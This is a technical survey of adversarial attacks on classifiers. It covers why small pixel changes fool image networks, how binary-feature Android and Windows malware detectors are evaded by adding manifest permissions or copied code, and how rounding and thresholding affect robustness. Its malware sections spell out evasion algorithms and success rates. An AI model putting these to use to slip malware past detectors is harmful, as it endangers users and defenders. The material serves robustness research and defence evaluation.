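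largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

If a classifier's score is linear, changing each of an image's n values by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by exactly ε times n times the mean absolute weight, unless some values are clipped to the valid range. Goodfellow and colleagues drew attention to the factor n. The limit ε applies to each value separately, so the possible shift grows with the number of values. With the same ε and mean absolute weight, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow 3.9 times the shift that the 784 values of an MNIST digit allow. This comparison assumes that the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs grows. If the mean absolute weight fell in proportion to 1/n, the extra inputs would give the attacker no advantage.

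*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares the combined effect of many small pixel changes to "accidental steganography". A linear classifier responds to whatever part of the image lines up with its weights, even when other patterns are much stronger. Random noise mostly cancels out, and training networks on noisy digits did little to protect them. Against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

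### Where the linear argument stops holding

Each of the ten classes has its own weights, and a perturbation that aligns with the weights of one class usually does not align with those of the other nine. Applying the formula to every class separately therefore overestimates the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the overestimate is worse for deep networks.

A deep network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear steps, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as a perturbation doesn't push any unit's input across zero, the output scores are linear functions of the pixels, and the argument applies with the gradient of the score in place of w. If the perturbation switches some units on or off, the gradient changes and the formula no longer gives the shift.

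These nonlinear steps also make resistance possible. Suppose a score should be 0 when a pixel t is 0, and 1 when t is 1. A linear function has to rise steadily between the two points, so a change of 0.1 always moves the score by 0.1. Two ReLU units can instead compute

5·max(0, t − 0.4) − 5·max(0, t − 0.6),

which stays at 0 until t reaches 0.4, climbs to 1 at 0.6 and then stays there. Changing t by 0.3 from either end has no effect. Goodfellow and colleagues make the general point with a theorem: a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any such function. The theorem does not say that ordinary training will find it.

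Goodfellow and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to argue that trained networks are too linear in practice. They varied ε along the FGSM direction and found that a deep network's scores changed linearly over long stretches, where the wrong answer stayed the same. They also tested two simpler classifiers on perturbed digits made for this network. When the deep network and a softmax classifier, which is nearly linear, both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear classifier, which responds only near learned reference points, chose the same wrong class as the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain all the errors.

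The linear argument explains why tiny changes can be enough to alter a classification, but it cannot give the worst possible shift for a deep network, as the results of Mądry and colleagues also show. On their CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of projected gradient descent lowered accuracy about ten percentage points further than FGSM did with the same ε. If the loss had been linear throughout the permitted range, a single step would have done as well as 20.

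### A few large changes

For binary features the calculation is different. Take a linear malware detector in which positive weights count towards "harmless". Suppose the attacker may switch on up to k features that the program lacks, chosen from an allowed set. Switching on feature i raises the score by wᵢ, so the attacker should choose the largest positive weights available:

largest shift = the sum of the k largest positive weights among the allowed, absent features.

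The number of features, n, no longer multiplies the shift. Extra features help the attacker only by widening the choice.

Suppose an image classifier and a malware detector both have a mean absolute weight of 0.01. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the image attacker can shift the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.01 = 0.784. The malware attacker may switch on ten of 10,000 binary features, which shifts the score by only 0.1 if those features have average weight. To match the image attacker, the ten features need an average weight of 0.0784, about eight times the mean.

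Whether a detector has ten such weights depends on how unevenly training spread its weights. If the 10,000 weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ten largest would average about 0.042, for a total shift of 0.42. The attacker would need about 20 additions to reach 0.784, assuming the program lacked all the useful features and the rules allowed the additions.

The weights in real detectors can be far more uneven. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) attacked DREBIN, a linear Android malware detector, using its 10,000 most useful features. All 100 malicious apps evaded it, after an average of 1.0 changed features. All the apps also evaded SecSVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, but the average rose to 6.2. The attackers could hide existing features as well as add new ones, so they had more options than in the calculation above.

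Spreading a linear classifier's weights evenly helps against a few large changes but can hurt against many small ones. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a Euclidean length of 1. Switching one feature from 0 to 1 shifts the first score by up to 1 and the second by 0.5. Raising all four inputs by 0.1 shifts the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The even weights that protect a malware detector would therefore make a linear image classifier more vulnerable under an L∞ limit.

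### Rounding, large jumps and programs that must still work

An L∞ limit is useless for binary features because every flip has size 1. A limit below 1 forbids all changes, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker flip every feature. Researchers instead count the flipped features, which is the L0 measure.

An attacker could treat the binary features as real numbers, run an image attack and round the result, but rounding undoes every change if ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.4, a 0 can rise only to 0.4 and a 1 can fall only to 0.6, so both round back to their original values. Larger changes can survive rounding, but an attack that raises 20 features from 0 to 0.3 each still loses all of its changes.

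Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured how rounding changes to 0 or 1 weakens attacks on an undefended Android malware detector. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which tends to produce small fractional changes, succeeded on 49.45% of the malware with the better of two simple rounding rules and on 100% with a rounding method designed for binary features. σ-zero, an attack that changes few features, succeeded on 94.88% and 100%, respectively. Poor rounding can therefore make a vulnerable detector look robust.

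A flip is also a large jump, whereas a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose the "harmless" score depends on a feature t through the formula 2t − 3t². At t = 0 the slope is 2, so switching the feature on appears to raise the score. Raising t to 0.1 would increase the score by 0.17, but raising it to 1 would lower the score by 1. An attacker changing a pixel could stop at 0.1 and recompute the gradient, but one changing a binary feature has to make the whole jump, as Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Recomputing the gradient after every flip keeps such errors from accumulating, but any single flip can still lower the score.

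The last obstacle is that the program has to keep working. An image attacker only has to keep the picture recognisable, and can usually raise or lower a pixel's value. A malware author who deletes the function that steals passwords may evade the detector, but the malware can no longer steal passwords. Most attacks therefore only add features, such as a permission that the program never uses. These attacks cannot benefit from removing suspicious features, and the allowed set in the formula contains only features that are absent and harmless to add.

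### Adding 20 features to an Android app

Grosse and colleagues adapted an image attack to these restrictions. They used the DREBIN detector's dataset of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app with 545,333 binary features, including permissions, hardware components, system calls and network addresses. More than half of the features are network addresses, most of which occur in only one app. A malicious app has 62 of the features on average.

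They trained networks with one to four hidden layers and 10 to 300 neurons per layer. Because malware makes up only about 4% of the dataset, they also varied its share of each training batch from 10% to 50%. Their main network, which had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, was about 98% accurate. It missed about 7% of the malware and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless apps.

The attacker could add up to 20 features, all in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. About 234,000 of the features come from this file, and adding one takes a single line and doesn't change the app's code. Grosse and colleagues chose the limit of 20 so that the altered apps would not stand out. With all 20 added, an average malicious app would go from 62 features to 82, and a quarter of malicious apps already have 83 or more.

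The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the "harmless" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Among the manifest features that the app lacks, find the one with the largest gradient entry.
3. If that entry is not positive, give up.
4. Otherwise, switch the feature from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the network now labels the app harmless or if the app has 20 new features. Otherwise, return to step 1.

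Grosse and colleagues report success rates of 50% to 84% in their text, counting only malware that the network had detected before the attack. However, their table includes three networks with lower rates of 35.31%, 36.62% and 40.97%. The most vulnerable network, at 84.05%, had two layers of ten neurons and needed 11.5 additions on average, compared with 17.8 for the most resistant.

The success rate varied so much, even within one design, that no single figure represents malware networks in general. For the network with two layers of ten neurons, it was 69.62% when malware made up 30% of each training batch, 55.88% at 40% and 84.05% at 50%. But even at the lowest rate, more than a third of the detected malware could escape by adding at most 20 features out of more than half a million. Grosse and colleagues compare their results with a success rate of up to 97% for the original attack on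 images of digits, and say they expected a drop because of the restrictions.

They then tried several defences on the main design. Using fewer features mostly made the networks more vulnerable, even though it leaves the attacker fewer options. A network trained only on manifest features was fooled up to 99% of the time, compared with about 62% before. They explain that each feature has more influence on the answer when a network has fewer of them, which agrees with the linear formula.

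Distillation, in which a second network learns from the output probabilities of the first, lowered the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the new network missed more unmodified malware. Further training on 100 adversarial examples lowered the rate for one network from 73% to 67%, but using 250 examples raised it to as much as 79%. Grosse and colleagues tested all these defences with the same algorithm, so an attack designed for a particular defence might have done better.

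### Changing many features at once

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for attacks that search more widely. They described Windows programs with 22,761 binary features, each recording whether a program uses a particular Windows function. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and an accuracy of 91.9%. The attacker could add any number of features in up to 50 steps but could not remove any.

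Two of the four malware attacks use rounding. The attacker treats the features as numbers between 0 and 1 and takes 50 FGSM steps of 0.02. Together the steps can move a feature from 0 to 1, but each is small enough for the gradient to be reliable. Suppose a feature starts at 0 and its gradient is positive for 40 steps, then negative for ten. The feature rises to 0.8 and falls back to 0.6. Deterministic rounding compares this value with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, and sets the feature to 1. Randomised rounding draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so it sets this one to 1 with a probability of 0.6.

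The other two attacks use only 0s and 1s throughout. In bit gradient ascent, the attacker switches on every feature whose gradient entry is at least the length of the whole gradient divided by √n, where n is the number of features. With four features and a gradient of (3, 1, 0, 0), the length is about 3.16 and the threshold is 1.58, so only the first feature changes. In bit coordinate ascent, the attacker changes only the feature with the most favourable gradient entry at each step. In both attacks, the attacker keeps the version with the highest loss.

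The table gives the share of malicious test programs that the detector missed. It compares an ordinary network with two that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on malware altered by one of the rounding attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained with deterministic rounding | Trained with randomised rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 99.7% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
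| Randomised rounding | 99.7% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 99.7% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 41.7% | 27.4% | 6.8% |
| Algorithm of Grosse and colleagues | 99.7% | 99.2% | 35.0% |

Almost all the malware could evade the ordinary network. Bit coordinate ascent did much worse than the algorithm of Grosse and colleagues, although both change one feature at a time. This may be partly due to a flaw in how bit coordinate ascent is defined. It can select a feature that the program already has, because removing that feature would raise the loss the most. The ban on removals then cancels the change, and the next step selects the same feature again. Anyone who tested the ordinary network with this attack alone would have concluded that it still caught 58.3% of the malware, when the real figure was at most 0.3%.

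Training on altered malware helped, but the protection depended on the attack used in training. The network trained with deterministic rounding resisted that attack well but failed almost completely against Grosse and colleagues' algorithm. Randomised rounding gave the best overall protection, but it also raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 8.2% to 11.8%.

### Twelve attacks and four defences

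Results like these are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own data and networks. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) ran twelve attacks on the same detectors. They used the algorithm of Grosse and colleagues, the four attacks of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, and MalGAN, in which a neural network learns to generate evasive feature lists. The other six attacks add features, remove them or alternate between the two, choosing features by gradient or at random. Podschwadt and Takabi note that one of these six is the same method as the algorithm of Grosse and colleagues, so only eleven of the attacks are different.

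The experiments used a version of the DREBIN data with only 500 features and a small dataset of 398 apps described by 330 permissions. On the DREBIN data, the detector missed 5.6% of the unmodified malware. Grosse and colleagues' algorithm raised this to 32.8%, and the two rounding attacks raised it to 15.0%. On the small dataset, the detector missed all the malware under each of the three attacks.

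Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting 500 features made the DREBIN detector harder to attack, whereas Grosse and colleagues found that using fewer features usually made theirs easier to attack. The two findings may be compatible, because the effect depends on which features remain. Grosse and colleagues got their worst result by keeping exactly the features their attacker could add. Selecting the 500 features that best separate malware from harmless apps could leave few that count strongly towards "harmless".

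The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection under some of the attacks for the four defences. The undefended figures match those for the small dataset. That dataset's test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, so one app accounts for about two percentage points.

| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Random feature nullification | Adversarial training | Three networks combined |
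|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 100% | 100% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Algorithm of Grosse and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Removing features by gradient | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 95.8% | 100% | 62.5% | 12.5% |

Random feature nullification sets randomly chosen features to 0, in both training and use, to make the gradient harder for an attacker to compute. Wang and colleagues proposed it and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and malware. The malware detector with this defence is useless in practice because it misses 85.6% of unmodified malware. Evasion by the deterministic rounding attack fell from 100% to 13.7%, but that figure is misleading on its own because the attack made the malware easier to detect.

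Only adversarial training gave substantial protection against attacks that use gradients to add features. It gave none against attacks that use gradients to remove them, and MalGAN still succeeded 62.5% of the time. MalGAN is an extreme case because it changed about 164 of the 330 features on average. Podschwadt and Takabi consider removing features less realistic, because the malware's author would have to find another way to get the same behaviour.

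### Changing a program as well as its features

In these experiments, the attacker changes a list of 0s and 1s and assumes that a matching program can exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) examines that assumption. An attacker who knows an image's new pixel values can save them as a picture, but no general procedure turns a list of features into a working program.

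Adding one feature to a program can add others. For example, a new function call needs valid parameters and may depend on other code, which the detector may also recognise. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features and write them as η. The attacker plans for x + δ, but the finished program has the features x + δ + η. The side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. For an ordinary attack on image pixels, η = 0.

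A real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list fools the classifier. The attacker must also be able to build a program with the changed features. If the attacker can produce every permitted change in a real object, as with pixels, then an attack on the list guarantees a real attack. A defender can use tests on feature lists to rule out attacks. If no permitted change to the list fools the classifier, no real program will evade the detector, provided the tester has described the permitted changes correctly.

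A modified program must also keep its original behaviour, look plausible to a human analyst and survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Counting the changed features does not test for these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues might not survive clean-up, because a defender could detect and ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses.

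To show that real attacks are possible, "Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" presents one that copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The experiments used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The paper reports that every malicious app evaded the detectors DREBIN and SecSVM, excluding apps on which the attack software failed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Evading SecSVM required changing more features, but this took little extra effort because copied code brings in many features at once. SecSVM was also the weaker detector before any attack, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

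Scano and colleagues later reran this attack and found it much less reliable. The original software produced only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN, none of which ran correctly, and no apps against SecSVM. After repairs, all the apps evaded both detectors, but with an average of 20.7 changed features for DREBIN and 26.6 for SecSVM. Their own attack averaged 1.0 and 6.2, and most of the difference came from side effects. When they compared 50 repaired apps with the originals, 32 still behaved as before according to their table, but 38 according to their text.

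After their own attack, 46 of 50 apps behaved as before. They also tested it without access to the detectors' weights, using at most 40 queries per app. Between 85% and 100% of the malware evaded detection, depending on the detector and dataset, or 78% to 92% after adjusting for broken apps. On VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners, the average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. A control that left the apps' code unchanged also lowered the share, to 22%. Earlier studies overstated their success by not checking properly whether the malware still worked, but the detectors are vulnerable, even though binary inputs require a different kind of attack.

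### Newer attacks and a defence that images lack

Recent attacks on feature lists have also overturned some favourable results for defences. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for binary features and tried it on eight defences. The most resistant, PAD-SMA, had stayed above 83.45% accuracy against 15 earlier gradient-based attacks that could make any number of changes. The new attack succeeded against it on 36.34% of the malware with fewer than ten changes, on 89.79% with up to 50 and on 94.56% with no limit. Against a network trained with randomised rounding, the method that had worked best for Al-Dujaili and colleagues, it succeeded 99.45% of the time with no limit. The results for small numbers of changes are more informative, because an attacker with no limit can make malware resemble a harmless program very closely.

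Some attackers no longer need gradients to choose which features to change. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses large language models instead. The attack succeeded on up to 97% of the malware and needed three attempts per app on average. Adversarial training lowered the success rate by more than 30% on average, but detectors remained seriously vulnerable where the attack was most successful.

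A common benchmark now makes defences easier to compare. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe a competition based on 1,461,078 binary features, with separate tests for altered feature lists and altered apps. Entrants had to keep false alarms on harmless apps below 1%. The winning entry, DeepTrust, passes each app through a series of differently trained networks until one meets a condition for giving the final answer. Its designers say an attacker cannot easily tell which network made the decision. But the attacker in the feature-list test could only query the detector and had limited knowledge of its design, so the result does not show how DeepTrust would fare against a white-box attack.

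Because attackers can only add features, another possible defence is a monotonic detector, in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. In the linear formula, this means that no feature has a positive weight towards "harmless", so the attacker gains nothing by adding features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this property to prove robustness. Monotonicity offers little protection for images, because an attacker can usually lower a pixel as easily as raise it.

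The guarantee reduces accuracy because harmless features can no longer count as evidence that a program is safe. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier study of monotonic detectors for Windows malware, in which the detection rate fell by 13% on average and false alarms were common. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead adapts randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an input and the majority label becomes the answer. The method uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the input can change without changing the answer.

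A monotonic detector also protects only against added features. If an attacker can hide a suspicious feature without changing the program's behaviour, the malware score can fall. Scano and colleagues' attack both hid and added features, and nearly all of the modified apps still worked.

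## Are pixel values really continuous, and does it matter for robustness?

Pixel values are discrete, because image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most attacks treat them as real numbers between 0 and 1. This makes little difference to robustness under the usual limits on perturbation size, although rounding can erase very small perturbations. The distribution of pixel values matters more. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, which makes the digits much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs.

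### How much freedom 256 levels allow

Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, an attacker can change a stored value by up to 8 in either direction or leave it alone, which gives 17 options. Values near the ends of the scale have fewer. For example, a value of 3 has only 12 options, the numbers from 0 to 11. If all 3,072 values of an image have 17 options, the attacker can choose among 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

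Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a level, or about 0.002, which is a sixteenth of the largest change that 8/255 allows. Rounding does not affect FGSM at this limit because FGSM moves every value by a whole number of levels. PGD often leaves values between levels because of its random start, but rounding cannot push them past a limit that is a whole number of levels. The MNIST limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, so a background pixel raised by the full amount must be rounded to 76 or 77, and 77 is over the limit.

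Rounding to whole levels removes any change of less than half a level. If an attack raises a stored value from 100 to 100.4, the file still holds 100. If a perturbation changes all n values by just under half a level, rounding removes it completely, even though its L2 length is almost (0.5/255) × √n. That length is 0.055 for MNIST, 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for a 299×299 colour photograph, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. The average L2 perturbations that Carlini and Wagner found were 32 times this length on MNIST but only three times on CIFAR-10. Rounding should therefore weaken attacks on large photographs the most.

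### Attacks lost in rounding

Carlini and Wagner first minimise their objective over real-valued pixels and then round each value to the nearest level. If rounding makes the attack fail, they use a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time to another whole level. The search never failed in their experiments, and their success rates count only images that can be stored in a file. On ImageNet they could obtain any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each value, which moves it by one level. Restricting pixels to whole levels therefore does not by itself protect a classifier.

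Many other researchers skipped the repair. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 published methods and concluded that rounding could affect 29 of them. They also ran 20 publicly available tools. After rounding, 14 lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table gives some of the results. The ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, and the tools attacked different networks, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

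| Method | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Basic iterative method | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, default settings | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| MIPVerify, a verification tool | MNIST | 42% | 0% |

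FGSM's small loss occurred because an ε of 0.3 equals 76.5 pixel levels, and it disappeared when Bu and colleagues set ε to 76/255. The basic iterative method had no loss because it changes pixel values by whole levels.

The MIPVerify result shows that rounding can matter even on MNIST. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the point where the label flips, so a small rounding error can undo it. Bu and colleagues ran the basic iterative method in Foolbox, which by default moves the finished image back towards the original until it only just fools the network. Rounding then made 90% of the successful attacks fail. Verification tools that work with real numbers can likewise report adversarial examples that no image file can store. This problem is separate from rounding errors in the tools' own arithmetic.

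Attacks can regain much of the success they lose to rounding. Bu and colleagues obtained from Carlini the version of the L2 attack with greedy repair, and on MNIST it recovered many of the lost successes without making the perturbations larger. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the gradient to round each value up if raising it would help the attack, and down otherwise. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 24% to 74% of the images after ordinary rounding, depending on the network, and on more than 99% after gradient-guided rounding. PGD still succeeded on about 98% or more after ordinary rounding, but its perturbation limit was 0.3, far more than the usual 8/255 if both figures are on the same scale.

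Cutting off the decimals also let more attacks succeed than rounding to the nearest level did, with success rates of 89% to 94% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. This is probably because truncation erases only the small upward changes. A value lowered from 100 to 99.7 becomes 99, which makes the downward change larger, whereas rounding returns it to 100.

Some attacks avoid the problem by rounding pixel values as they run. DDN, which ranked first under L2 in AttackBench, rounds the image after every step. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) argue that the task should be defined this way, because an attacker wants to publish an image and published images have whole-number pixels. Their attack also corrects for the change in the perturbation's length that rounding causes.

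Treating pixel values as continuous is a reasonable simplification when measuring robust accuracy at 8/255. It may make a classifier look slightly less robust than it is, because it allows some perturbations that an image file cannot store. Rounding matters more in studies of the smallest successful perturbation, where an attack can appear to succeed with such a perturbation.

### Why a threshold works on MNIST

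Most MNIST pixels are either background or solid ink, with greys mainly along the edges of strokes. A classifier can exploit this with a threshold that replaces every value below 0.5 with 0 and every other value with 1.

As with malware features, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a value of exactly 0 or 1. At the usual limit of 0.3, a 0 can rise only to 0.3 and a 1 can fall only to 0.7. If all the pixels start at exactly 0 or 1, the rest of the classifier receives the same image with or without the perturbation. This holds for every attack within this limit, including attacks not yet invented.

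At ε = 0.3, an attacker can still push any grey pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold of 0.5. A pixel of 0.45 needs a change of only 0.05, which thresholding turns into a change from 0 to 1. On real MNIST digits, thresholding therefore removes most of the perturbation but amplifies the part that remains at the edges of strokes.

CIFAR-10 has far more middle values than MNIST. If the values of a photograph were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them, or 193 of 3,072, would lie within 8/255 of the threshold. An attacker could push each of these across the threshold, switching it between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner changed only 13 pixels on average to get a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, although they could pick any pixels. Moving the threshold does not help, because other values lie close to the new one.

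Using several colours instead of two has the same problem. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) examines defences that replace each pixel with the nearest of a few fixed colours. These work if the pixels form clusters so far apart that no permitted change can move a pixel from one cluster to another. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million different colours, and their pixels do not form such clusters.

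### Binarisation as a baseline

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured how much robustness thresholding pixel values provides by itself. They trained an otherwise ordinary convolutional network on binarised digits and applied the same threshold during testing. They compared it with an undefended network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then considered the best defence.

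They also tested their own classifier, ABS (analysis by synthesis), which learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. A second version, Binary ABS, applies a threshold to the test image first. A threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which stops ordinary gradient attacks. The same problem made thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s, look stronger than it was. Schott and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if there were no threshold, and added attacks that need no gradients. The table gives accuracy under the best attack for each image.

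| Test | Undefended | Threshold only | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L∞, limit 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L2, limit 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L0, limit 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

At the standard L∞ limit of 0.3, the threshold raised accuracy from 0% to 64% without any adversarial training. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not do much better than binarisation. The median L∞ perturbation needed to fool each network supports this, since it was 0.34 for both, but at the 0.3 limit the adversarially trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate. The ranking depends heavily on the exact limit, as the adversarially trained network also beat Binary ABS at 0.3 but was well behind it at 0.35.

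Under L2, the threshold made both kinds of classifier less robust. An attacker can turn a background pixel into ink by raising it only to 0.5, so an L2 limit of 1.5 is enough to switch nine background pixels (0.5 × √9 = 1.5). Without the threshold, turning the same nine pixels fully to ink would take an L2 perturbation of 3. Grey pixels need even smaller changes to cross the threshold.

### Making digits greyer and photographs more binary

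If the distribution of pixel values explains much of the difference between the datasets, changing that distribution should change robust accuracy even when the images show the same things. Ding, Lui and colleagues tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) by making MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on that version.

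They made the digits greyer by smoothing. For a smoothing level s, they replaced each pixel with the larger of its original value and the average of the s×s square around it. A background pixel with three ink pixels in its 3×3 square rises from 0 to 0.33, while an ink pixel stays at 1, so the strokes gain a grey border.

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which changes each pixel value x to

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

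At p = 2 the image stays the same. Larger values push pixels towards 0 or 1, and an infinite p makes every pixel binary. Values below 2 pull pixels towards 0.5. For example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at p = 1, 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16.

Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially on every version, and attacked the second with PGD. These are the MNIST results at ε = 0.3:

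| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothing 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothing 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothing 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Smoothing 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothing 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
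| Smoothing 7 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Smoothing 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Smoothing hardly affected the normally trained networks, so the digits remained easy to recognise. But robust accuracy fell by 15 percentage points from the binarised version to the smoothest one.

The effect on CIFAR-10 was larger. The last column gives the share of images for which the attack, with a limit of 8/255, could not change the network's answer, right or wrong.

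| Saturation level p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
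| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.4% at p = 16, while an ordinary network lost only about two points of clean accuracy. From p = 16 upwards, the adversarially trained network makes nearly all of its remaining errors even without an attack. At the highest values of p, the ordinary network also does worse, so the images have lost useful information.

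Saturation is not a defence for ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues let the attacker change the image after saturation, but if a classifier saturated its own inputs, an attacker would change the photograph first, and saturation would magnify the change. At p = 16, raising a middle-grey pixel from 0.5 by 8/255 moves the saturated value from 0.5 to 0.85.

### A proof for binarised digits

PGD can miss adversarial perturbations, so Ding and colleagues also trained a network on binarised MNIST with a method by Wong and Kolter that proves an upper limit on the error. The network had 97.65% accuracy on clean images and a proven error of at most 3.00% on perturbed ones. On ordinary MNIST, the same method could only prove that the error was at most 37.70%. They raised ε from 0.01 to 0.3 over the first half of training, so the guarantees are presumably for 0.3, although the paper does not state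 a separate ε for the test.

A simple threshold gives a better guarantee on the binarised digits. It undoes every change below 0.5, so a classifier with a threshold in front has a certified accuracy equal to its clean accuracy. For the ordinary network in the MNIST table, this would be 98.5%. The same defence works on fully saturated CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network would have a certified accuracy of 80.3%. The proof by Ding and colleagues therefore confirms that binary images are easy to defend, but gives little evidence of how strong the training method is.

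### What else might explain the difference

An attacker has less room to change a pixel at 0 or 1 than one in the middle of the range, because clipping blocks changes in one direction. Ding and colleagues tested whether this explains the effect by letting PGD move pixels below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy fell from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 images and stayed at 95.1% on the original MNIST digits. It dropped noticeably only on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. Clipping therefore explains little of the effect.

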